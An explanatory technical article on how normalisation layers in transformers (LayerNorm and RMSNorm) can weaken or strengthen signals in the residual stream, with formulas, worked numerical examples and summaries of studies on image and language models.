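# Normalisation layers as signal gates in the transformer residual stream

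## What does a normalisation layer do, and how could it gate a signal?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a vector of numbers for each token, and changes these vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Before a layer reads a vector, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size. Designers included this step to keep training stable. But the size depends on everything in the vector, so when one part of the network makes the vector longer, the next layer receives every other signal in it more weakly. When the vector gets shorter, the next layer receives those signals more strongly. Gating by normalisation means weakening or strengthening a signal in this way, by changing the divisor while the signal itself stays the same.

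### The residual stream

The vector that a transformer holds for each token is the residual stream. The name and much of the vocabulary around it come from work on reverse-engineering language models, in particular from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token, and each layer then adds its output to it. At any depth the stream is therefore a plain sum:

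$$x = c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots$$

where $c_0$ is the embedding and every later term is something a layer has added. Each term is a write, and whatever produces it is a component: the embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron inside an MLP layer.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each token it can see by a matrix to get a "value", then takes a weighted average of the values. It sets the weights by comparing the current token's vector with the others. It then multiplies the average by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current token. Textbooks usually describe the last step as stacking the averages from all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals a sum with one term per head,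 so each head can be treated as a separate component. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies these by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream.

Whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there unless another component writes the opposite. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so different components can write in different directions with little interference.

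At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Each logit is the dot product of the final normalised stream and one row of the unembedding. A logit is therefore a readout, a linear measurement of the normalised stream. The rows of a later layer's input weights are also readouts, and so is a probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the stream to test whether it carries some piece of information.

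### Where the normalisation sits

In the original transformer of 2017 the normalisation came after each addition, so the stream itself shrank or grew to a standard size at every layer. Most models now have the pre-norm layout, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes as the current standard. With $f$ for an attention or MLP layer and $\mathrm{LN}$ for the normalisation, the two layouts are

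$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + f(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

In the pre-norm layout, each layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, while the stream itself stays unnormalised. The model normalises the stream once more after the last layer, just before the unembedding.

Training difficulties motivated the switch. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that the expected gradients near the output of a freshly initialised post-norm model are large, which makes training unstable at high learning rates. Such models need a "warm-up", a phase in which the learning rate climbs slowly from almost nothing. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimiser but no warm-up scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure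 of overlap with reference translations, against about 34 with warm-up. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up.

A by-product of this choice matters more for gating than the choice itself. Because nothing rescales the stream, its length can build up. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the stream grew longer with depth, with a large spread between tokens, and that the growth was extreme in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. *Peri-LN* (2025) likens the pre-norm stream to a highway: an output of large magnitude, once on it, carries on through the rest of the model. (Some newer designs also normalise what a layer writes, which limits this.)

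### The two formulas and their geometry

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the first of the two operations in common use, LayerNorm. For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2}.$$

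Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns in training, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The model computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh for every token at every normalisation layer, whereas $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay fixed after training.

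The second operation, RMSNorm, drops the mean and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2} = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), hypothesising that LayerNorm's success comes from rescaling and that centring contributes little. Across several tasks, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. Meta's Llama models use RMSNorm. The normalisation scale is the divisor in either formula, $\sigma$ or $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$.

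LayerNorm looks like a piece of statistics, but it has a simple geometric reading, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, set out and Gupta and colleagues developed. Subtracting the mean from every entry is the same as removing the part of $x$ that lies along the all-ones vector. Call what is left $x_\perp$. Its length is exactly $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, so dividing by $\sigma$ stretches or shrinks it to length $\sqrt d$, whatever its length was before:

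$$\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} = \sqrt d\,\frac{x_\perp}{\lVert x_\perp\rVert}.$$

The gain then multiplies each coordinate by its own fixed factor, and the bias shifts the result. In a four-dimensional stream, for example, the vector $x = (5, 5, -1, -1)$ has mean 2, so centring gives $(3, 3, -3, -3)$. Dividing by the standard deviation, 3, gives $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which has length 2, the square root of the number of dimensions.

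RMSNorm skips the first step. In all seven models that Gupta and colleagues examined, including those with RMSNorm, the stream on average had almost no component along the all-ones vector to begin with, so skipping this step makes little difference on average. Both operations include the division, which cut the spread in vector lengths by a factor of between 10 and 100, depending on the model. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on one ellipsoid around the origin, whose shape depends only on the learned gain. A layer that reads from the stream therefore receives the stream's direction but not its length.

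### What the weights can absorb

Most of a normalisation layer is redundant, in the sense that the next matrix could do the same work. Suppose the next layer multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Write $P$ for the matrix that removes the all-ones component. Then

$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{Px}{\sigma} + \beta\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\bigl(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\bigr)\,x \;+\; (W\beta + b).$$

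A new weight matrix, $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P$, now includes the gain and the centring, and a new bias includes the normalisation bias. Researchers call this "folding" and often do it before analysing a model, because it leaves fewer parts to study without changing the model's output.

The factor $1/\sigma$ cannot be folded into a fixed matrix. A fixed matrix doubles its output when its input doubles, but normalisation gives the same output for $x$ and $2x$, since $\sigma$ doubles along with the vector (Ba and colleagues list this invariance among the properties of their method). Batch normalisation, an older method, can be folded in completely because its means and standard deviations are averages over training data, which are constants by the time the model is in use.

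Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their analysis, partly because it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". This simplification is sensible for many purposes, but it omits that scaling, which is the only term through which a component can affect signals it does not directly modify.

### One divisor for every signal

After folding, a readout along a direction $r$ equals $r \cdot x/\sigma$ plus a constant. Since $x$ is a sum of writes, the readout has one term for each component, and every term is divided by the same $\sigma$. A component can therefore change the readout in the ordinary way, by writing along $r$, or by changing $\sigma$.

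Suppose another component adds $(4, -4, 4, -4)$ to the four-dimensional stream from before. This is an orthogonal write with respect to a readout along $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, because the four products, 4, −4, −4 and 4, sum to zero. The mean of the stream is still 2, but the standard deviation rises from 3 to 5, so the readout after normalisation drops from 4 to 2.4. The signal in the stream is unchanged, but the next layer receives only 60% of what it received before. A write that points against the rest of the stream can increase the readout, because it makes the stream shorter.

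A change of scale is a blunt gate because it multiplies all the writes at a token by the same factor, leaving their proportions to each other unchanged. Gates in other networks can let one signal through while holding back another. The size of the writes relative to the folded biases does change, because those biases are constants in the formula and do not scale with the writes. Each token has its own divisor, so a large write at one position does not immediately affect the scale at any other.

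Whether a trained model has room for writes of this sort depends partly on how many spare directions the stream has. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices of large models mostly use a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, leaving many directions that the unembedding hardly reads. But they also expected heavy competition for space, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream. Directions that no later layer reads may be much rarer than directions that the unembedding doesn't read, which are probably common.

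### A precedent in image models

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a network might learn to exploit its own normalisation, before the idea was applied to language models. The proposal was meant to explain a flaw in StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces. StyleGAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs and so pushes the generator to improve. Most of StyleGAN's images contained a blob that looked like a drop of water. Even when the blob was hard to see in the finished image, it appeared in the generator's internal activations from a resolution of about 64×64 pixels upwards, and it got stronger with each increase in resolution. This was odd, because the discriminator should have caught such a regular fault and training should have removed it.

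StyleGAN used instance normalisation, which takes each feature map (the grid of activations for one learned feature across the image), subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. The divisor is computed over all positions in a map, whereas a transformer's is computed over all dimensions at one token. Instance normalisation removes information about how strong the features are relative to each other. Karras and colleagues hypothesised that the droplet was a way round this. A strong spike in one small spot dominates the map's statistics, so the generator can control the scale of the rest of the map by setting the spike's height.

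They had two pieces of evidence. First, the droplets disappeared completely when they replaced the normalisation step with "demodulation", which divides by the output size expected under statistical assumptions. It calculates that size from the weights, not from the feature map's actual contents, so a spike cannot influence the divisor. Image quality on the standard measure barely changed (4.39 against 4.40, where lower is better). Second, the droplet failed to form in perhaps 0.1% of images, and these images were badly corrupted. In the example they printed, the facial features were too strong at the resolution where the droplet should have appeared and overshot at the next, and several stray droplets followed. This fits the gating account well, but it is an observation of rare failures, not an experiment in which someone removed the droplet from a good image.

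Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) offered a less purposeful explanation in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*. They argued that the random noise StyleGAN injects at every layer occasionally produces a few very large values in the background of the image, which instance normalisation then amplifies. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels in a map holds nearly all the magnitude, normalisation gives those pixels values of about $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ standard deviations, or roughly 16 for a spike of 4 pixels in a 32×32 map. When they generated the same face several times with different noise, the face hardly changed but the droplet moved.

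The disappearance of the droplets cannot decide between the two accounts, since both predict it. Noise seems to influence where the droplet lands, but it can hardly be the whole cause, because Tan and colleagues also trained a generator without noise inputs and it still produced droplets. When they switched off the unit with the strongest activation at the droplet, the droplet appeared elsewhere. The corrupted images favour Karras and colleagues' account, because removing a mere by-product of noise should not corrupt the image. Tan and colleagues' derivation agrees that the spike supplies almost all of the standard deviation by which the rest of the map is divided.

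## How does writing in one direction change the reading of another?

When a write leaves a signal untouched, its effect on how that signal is read depends on the write's length relative to the stream's and on the angle between the write and the stream.

Let $r$ be the direction of a readout, $x$ the stream, and $c$ a write orthogonal to $r$, so that $r\cdot c=0$. Assume RMSNorm without its gain for the moment. Before the write, the reading is $\sqrt d\,(r\cdot x)/\lVert x\rVert$. After it, the numerator is the same, since $r\cdot(x+c)=r\cdot x$, but the denominator is $\lVert x+c\rVert$. The write has multiplied the reading by

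$$g=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert x+c\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2\rho\cos\theta+\rho^2}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $c$ and $x$. The readout direction has dropped out of the formula, so every readout orthogonal to $c$ changes by the same factor. The formula also holds for LayerNorm, provided that $x$ and $c$ stand for the centred vectors.

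### When a write suppresses and when it amplifies

If the write is at right angles to the stream, $\cos\theta=0$ and the gain is $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$, which is below 1 for any nonzero write. A write a tenth as long as the stream leaves 99.5% of the reading, one as long as the stream leaves 71%, one three times as long leaves 32%, and one ten times as long leaves 10%. A large enough write can bring the reading arbitrarily close to zero.

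Before training, writes are also usually nearly at right angles to the stream. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) shows that each block of a freshly initialised pre-norm network adds a nearly orthogonal output of roughly fixed size, so the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of blocks. Signals already in the stream therefore shrink relative to its length unless later writes renew them.

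Amplification requires $g>1$, which means $2\rho\cos\theta+\rho^2<0$, or

$$\cos\theta<-\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

A write can amplify the reading of another direction only if it points against the rest of the stream, and a longer write must do so more directly. A write more than twice as long as the stream can never amplify, because even if it points directly against the stream, it overshoots and leaves a longer vector pointing the other way. At a fixed angle $\theta$ beyond 90 degrees between the write and the stream, amplification is greatest when the write's length relative to the stream is $\rho=-\cos\theta$, which gives a gain of $1/\sin\theta$.

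Amplification is also limited, because a write orthogonal to $r$ cannot remove the part of the stream along $r$. At most, it can cancel everything else, which gives a gain of $1/|\cos\varphi|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $x$ and $r$. A signal that accounts for 1% of the stream's squared length can therefore grow at most tenfold, and one that accounts for half can grow by at most 41%. The reading can never exceed $\sqrt d\,\lVert r\rVert$, since, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) points out, the division never yields a vector longer than $\sqrt d$. To amplify a reading, a write must match what is already in the stream closely enough to cancel it, but it only has to be large to suppress one.

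### A worked example

For example, the four-dimensional stream $x=(3,4,0,0)$ has length 5, so its RMS is $5/\sqrt4=2.5$ and a readout of its first coordinate gives a reading of $3/2.5=1.2$. Every write in the table below leaves the first coordinate at 3. The last column gives the output of a neuron that adds a bias of −1 to the reading and applies ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

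| Write | Stream afterwards | RMS | Reading | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 12, 0) | (3, 4, 12, 0) | 6.5 | 0.46 | 0 |
| (0, −4, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| (0, −8, 0, 0) | (3, −4, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The write of 12 is orthogonal to the stream and has $\rho=2.4$, so the formula gives a gain of $1/\sqrt{1+5.76}=0.38$. The write of −4 removes everything from the stream except the signal, so the resulting reading of 2.0 is the highest that any write orthogonal to the readout could produce here. Doubling that write to −8 returns the gain to 1, because $\cos\theta=-0.8$ equals $-\rho/2$.

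The neuron's response is more abrupt than the reading's. The write of 12 cuts the reading to 38% of its former value but cuts the neuron's output to nothing, because the bias stays at −1 while the reading shrinks. In general, a neuron with a negative bias $b$ fires only if

$$r\cdot x>|b|\,\sigma,$$

with $\sigma$ the normalisation scale. Measured in the stream, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 6.5, and the signal of 3 no longer reaches it. With a positive bias the effect runs the other way: a neuron that a negative reading has kept silent can start to fire when the scale grows. Without any bias there is no switch, since halving the input of a ReLU merely halves its output.

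### Where trained models keep their thresholds

How often such switching can happen depends on whether real neurons rely on their bias parameters. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured this in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The typical MLP neuron in Phi-2 is active at fewer than 8% of positions. It is off by default because its weights have a negative component along a direction that is present in the stream at nearly every token. In the middle layers, the neuron's coupling to this direction outweighed its bias parameter for more than 99.9% of neurons, typically by a factor of about 50. Tuomi found the same arrangement in six other models, including three whose MLP neurons have no bias parameter.

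Normalisation divides this kind of threshold along with the signal. If the scale doubles, the signal and the offset that opposes it both halve, so the neuron's input keeps its sign and the neuron fires more weakly without switching off. LayerNorm's learned bias $\beta$ is an exception, because the model adds it after dividing. In the LayerNorm models that fit the pattern, it added between 7% and 26% to the offset, so some switching is still possible. Two OPT models, the only ones in the comparison that use ReLU, broke the pattern. Their neurons had almost no standing offset, and most of what they had came from the bias parameter.

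Tuomi also reports that feeding Phi-2 a single token repeatedly increased the LayerNorm divisor by a factor of 8 to 15 and raised the share of positions at which neurons were active in layer 24 from 0.087 to 0.791. Tuomi attributes the extra firing to the larger divisor, which shrank the inhibiting offset. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the division shrinks excitation by the same factor and cannot by itself turn a negative input into a positive one. The repeated token also changes what the stream contains, which presumably accounts for much of the extra firing.

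### Suppression and amplification in trained networks

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, tested the right-angle case in transformers that generate video by gradually removing noise. These models have massive activations, extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions. If one dimension has magnitude $A$ and the squares of all the others sum to $E$, RMSNorm multiplies the others by

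$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+A^2/E}},$$

which is the formula above with $\rho=A/\sqrt E$. For LayerNorm the same expression holds approximately when $A$ is large and the stream has many dimensions.

In Wan2.1-1.3B, an open video model, researchers changed one residual-stream dimension after block 9 at the tokens where it is normally large, then measured what block 10 wrote at those tokens. Setting the dimension to zero raised the attention and MLP writes to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size. Raising it to 2.5 times its highest value anywhere in the video cut them to about half. MLP writes at the unaltered interior tokens stayed close to normal, as expected when each token has its own divisor. If writes were proportional to the normalised input, the increase after zeroing would mean that this dimension usually holds about 40% to 55% of the squared length at the altered tokens. The experiment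 does not fully isolate the effect of scale, because block 10 may also read the altered dimension directly, but the writes rose and fell as the formula predicts.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) give a clear example of amplification in much smaller models. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, they trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each on groups of three tokens. One token in each group stands for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for effects, each of which matches the cause with a fixed probability. The tokens appear in random order. After one effect, the correct log-odds are $\lambda$ in favour of the cause having the matching value, and after two effects that agree, they are $2\lambda$.

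The models' attention roughly averages the tokens, so the component of the stream that carries the evidence is about the same after two agreeing effects as after one. Most of the increase comes from the final LayerNorm, which divides by a smaller number after the second effect because the stream is shorter. It is shorter because the parts of the embeddings that mark which of the three variables a token stands for sum to zero. The average of any two of these parts equals minus half of the third, so they largely cancel, while the evidence parts don't cancel because they agree.

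To check this, Mohammadpour and Franke added a fixed amount along the evidence direction just after attention. The output moved further after two effects than after one, by almost exactly the ratio of the two normalisation scales. For combinations held out of training, the stream shrank only 67% as much as usual, and the models' log-odds fell short of $2\lambda$. This is good evidence that training can produce a computation that depends on the scale, although they caution that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

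### Which directions count as orthogonal

The learned gain changes which writes are orthogonal to a readout. If the next layer's weight row is $w$ and the gain is $\gamma$, a write must be orthogonal to the folded readout $\gamma\odot w$ to avoid changing the signal directly. Suppose $w=(1,1)$ and $\gamma=(2,\,0.5)$. The write $(1,-1)$ is orthogonal to $w$, but its dot product with the folded readout $(2,\,0.5)$ is 1.5, so it changes the signal directly.

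The model computes the scale before it applies the gain, so a write to a low-gain dimension can shrink the next layer's other inputs while adding little to what that layer reads. If the gain is 0.01, the write counts in full towards the stream's length, but the next layer receives only 1% of it. Trained models do have very small gains at some of their largest dimensions. At the final normalisation, writing along a direction that the unembedding maps to almost nothing has a similar effect on the logits. The directions that work this way differ between layers, because each layer has its own gain and weights.

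In most other directions, a write that suppresses existing signals also sends later layers a new one. The normalised vector always has the same length, so the new write gains whatever share of the squared length the other signals lose. In the worked example, the write of 12 changes the normalised stream from (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) to (0.46, 0.62, 1.85, 0), and the squares sum to 4 in both cases. A layer that reads the third coordinate now receives a strong signal there, so the write acts purely as a gate only for layers that largely ignore that coordinate.

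RMSNorm and LayerNorm respond differently to a write along the all-ones direction. Adding 2 to every entry of (3, 4, 0, 0) raises its RMS from 2.5 to about 4.2, so under RMSNorm the write weakens every readout orthogonal to it. LayerNorm's output does not change, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean and the standard deviation stays at 1.8. Riechers derives a related result for readouts of LayerNorm's output. A readout whose weights are the reciprocals of the gains returns the same constant for every token, because it would measure the mean that LayerNorm has subtracted.

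As the scale grows and suppression becomes extreme, a readout orthogonal to the write approaches a constant that does not depend on the token: $w\cdot\beta$ plus the next layer's own bias. In the log-odds formula that Mohammadpour and Franke use, the contribution of the learned bias is also not divided by the scale, and they subtract it before comparing scales.

### One number for every readout

A change of scale multiplies all linear readouts orthogonal to the write by the same positive factor, so they keep their signs and their order. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) applies this to classification, where multiplying every score by the same positive factor leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged.

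This limits how useful such a gate can be. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) compared explicit learned gates placed after each normalisation layer. Models with a separate gate value for each dimension clearly beat the baseline, while models with a single value for the whole vector roughly matched it. A single gate value evidently adds little when a model can already adjust its normalisation scale, though the comparison does not show how much the models use that scale as a gate.

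Thresholds restore some selectivity, because a change of scale can change which neurons are active if their biases are added after the division. For example, two neurons that take the same reading but have biases of −0.3 and −1 both fire when the reading is 1.2, but only the first fires when it is 0.46.

### The derivative, and why scaling everything does nothing

For small writes, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) describes the effect. Everett gives it for RMSNorm without its gain, as does *Chaos in reason* (2026), which uses it to study how small differences grow or shrink from layer to layer:

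$$J=\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I-\frac{xx^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes the radial part of a small change, which is the part that lies along the stream. The factor in front rescales what remains. LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same form for the centred stream and also removes the all-ones component.

For a small write $c$ orthogonal to the readout, multiplying out gives

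$$r\cdot Jc=-\rho\cos\theta\times(\text{current reading}).$$

The reading falls if the write points along the stream and rises if it points against it. If the write is at right angles to the stream, the derivative is zero, and all of the suppression comes from the $\rho^2$ term in the full formula. For example, adding the write (0, 0, 12, 0) to a stream at (3, 4, 0, 0) reduces the reading of the first coordinate by 62%, but the derivative at (3, 4, 0, 0) predicts no change. Researchers who estimate a component's influence from gradients can miss much of this kind of gating.

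Multiplying the whole stream by a positive number doesn't change the normalised output, because this moves the stream only radially and the Jacobian satisfies $Jx=0$. A write changes the balance only if it changes the stream's length and the signal by different factors.

This invariance holds for the layer that reads the stream but not for the whole network, because the layer adds an output of unchanged size to a stream that is now longer or shorter. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* describes the consequence in small transformers trained on tasks where the size of the input should not matter. Models consisting only of attention applied to normalised inputs easily learned to ignore size. In full transformers, the residual stream made this harder, and the trained model compensated by adding attention outputs longer than the existing stream vectors, which reduced the influence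 of the older content.

### Computing with normalisation alone

If the scale can work as a gate, normalisation should be able to compute things that a linear map cannot. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* (Winsor, 2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, demonstrates this in toy models. It reduces LayerNorm to its essential step, dividing a vector by its length, and combines that step with linear maps and shifts.

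If points lie on a circle of radius 1, multiplying their horizontal coordinates by 5 and then normalising pushes most of them towards the left or right edge. A horizontal coordinate of 0.5, for example, becomes about 0.94. This approximates the sign of the input, and Winsor suggests that a network could use it to turn a temperature into "hot" or "cold". Adding 2 to the horizontal coordinates before normalising, instead of multiplying them, folds the circle, so that 1 and −1 both become 1, while 0 becomes 0.89. This behaves like an absolute value and could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones. The fold is a case of suppression by an orthogonal write, because the points in the middle have the largest vertical coordinates, which lengthen the vector and so weaken the horizontal reading.

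Winsor then trained small networks with normalisation as their only non-linear step. One with three dimensions per layer learned to separate two interleaved spirals. Another, with more layers, was given a sphere cut into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. It folded the sphere until a plane could almost separate the two classes. Neither network is a language model, so the experiments show what normalisation can compute, but not whether large models use it that way.

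Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) later formalised the idea in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*. Their solution to XOR, the standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve, works as a simple gate. The task is to separate the points (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0). A linear map sends each point to a pair whose first entry is proportional to the difference between the point's coordinates and whose second is always 0.5. This gives (0, 0.5) for the first class and (±0.71, 0.5) for the second. Normalising each pair to length 1 changes the second entry to 1 for the first class and 0.58 for the second. The difference between the coordinates is written only to the first entry, but after normalisation a difference of either sign reduces the value read from the second.

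They also proved that a network of linear maps and LayerNorm with only three neurons per layer can fit any labelling of $m$ examples if the number of layers grows in proportion to $m$. The proof constructs suitable weights but does not show that training would find them. However, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* that a network with only one normalisation between two linear layers, however wide, cannot approximate $\cos(\pi x)$ with an error below 1, which is the error from predicting zero everywhere. Splitting the vector into many groups, each with its own divisor, removes this limitation. A standard transformer has one divisor per token at each normalisation layer, so any such power must come from depth or from its other non-linear parts.

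In the discussion below Winsor's post, a reader compared LayerNorm with lateral inhibition, in which active neurons in a brain dampen their neighbours. Another pointed to divisive normalisation, a common neuroscience model of lateral inhibition that divides each neuron's activity by a constant plus a weighted sum of the activity of others. LayerNorm does resemble these models, but only loosely. In the biological models, each neuron's input passes through its own non-linear response before the inhibition, whereas LayerNorm squares every entry, so a large negative value suppresses the rest as much as a large positive one. The biological formula also has a separate weight for each pair of neurons, so a neuron can inhibit some neighbours more than others, while LayerNorm counts every dimension equally.

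*Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) describes training artificial inhibitory neurons to perform layer normalisation. One group of these neurons subtracted and another divided. A circuit that could only subtract reproduced the statistics of layer normalisation less well.

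## How far does a change of scale reach through later layers?

In a pre-norm transformer, an early write stays in the stream unless a later component writes the opposite, so every later normalisation at that token divides by a scale that includes it. The reductions do not compound, because each layer normalises the stream afresh. If a write cuts the reading of another signal in layer 2 to 71% of what it would have been, and nothing else changes, the reading in layer 20 is also cut to 71%. In practice, the layers in between also write to the stream, and its norm grows.

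### Growth with depth

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer. This figure comes from 2023 measurements on dozens of prompts, excluding the first token, which behaves differently. The growth is close to exponential from layer 5 to layer 41. Training must have produced much of it, since the square-root growth of an untrained network would be at most 2% per layer by layer 24.

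Growing 4.5% per layer, the stream doubles in length about every 16 layers and is 8.3 times as long after 48. The table applies the gain formula to a write made at the start, assuming the rest of the stream grows at this rate and stays at right angles to the write. Each entry is another signal's reading as a percentage of what it would be without the write.

| Initial length of the write, relative to the rest of the stream | At once | After 24 layers | After 48 layers |
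|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 94% | 99% |
| 3 | 32% | 69% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 64% |

An early write can therefore act as a gate through the whole model only if its norm is very large or later layers renew it. Growth of the residual stream also weakens the signals. Even without such a write, a signal of fixed norm from the start of GPT-2 XL falls to 12% of its initial value, measured after normalisation, by the end of the model.

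One reason for the growth may be that overshadowing old content is easier than cancelling it. Suppose the stream carries a signal of 6 with a normalisation scale of 3 at one token, and a signal of 12 with a scale of 6 at another. A later layer reads 2 in both cases, so if it responds by writing −6, it erases all of the first signal but only half of the second. Writing new content slightly larger than the old avoids this problem because it doesn't require information about the scale.

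The weights of GPT-2 XL partly fit this explanation. The matrices through which attention heads write grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. Between layers 30 and 43, the MLP outputs also grow at that rate when the inputs are random vectors of constant length, so the growth there is built into the weights. However, random vectors are an imperfect test because they activate far more neurons than real text does. In some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the stream gets shorter over part of its depth, so cancellation must be possible.

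### Blindness to the length of the stream

A pre-norm layer receives only the stream's direction, but how far its output turns the stream depends on the stream's length. A write of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns the stream by 27 degrees. If an earlier component has lengthened the stream to 40, the same write turns it by only 7 degrees. A large early write therefore weakens later contributions as well as the signals already present. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, describe pre-norm as an implicit inhibitor for this reason.

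A layer can compensate for average growth in the stream's length by learning larger weights, as GPT-2 XL evidently does. Differences in length between tokens are harder to compensate for. Figliolia and Millidge argue that a layer can only match the average length, so it writes too little where the stream is unusually long and too much where it is unusually short. But a layer could determine the length if the stream contained one component of the same length at every token, so their claim that it has no way to do so is too strong. Normalisation would divide that component by the scale, and the layer could work out the scale from the result. The model would have to learn to maintain and use such a component.

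Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also discourages compensation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the writes of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, while the writes grew more slowly. The length of the writes relative to the stream was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and recovered only in the last few layers. In much of the first half, the writes pointed partly against the stream, but not strongly enough to stop its growth.

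Small writes in late layers need not be a defect. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of the model, the layers after them computed almost the same things as before, but the next-token prediction changed about as much as it did when earlier layers were skipped. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction independently of each other, and these adjustments may not need to be large.

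Figliolia and Millidge tested whether separating the stream's length from its direction helps. Multiplying each write by the current scale made training unstable, because early writes pointed largely along the stream and made its length grow exponentially. Their final design removes the part of each write that lies along the stream, controls the length of the rest, and tracks the stream's overall length separately. It trained to a lower loss than ordinary transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. Streams in the ordinary models grew up to 120 times as long as those in the new design. The design changes several things at once, so the gains support the blindness account but may also have other causes.

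### Do layers overshoot and then correct each other?

If layers sometimes write too much because normalisation removes the residual vector's length from their input, later layers might learn to undo the excess. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found a pattern consistent with this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared each layer's total write with the next layer's on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two writes pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Writes from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and neither did those from neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

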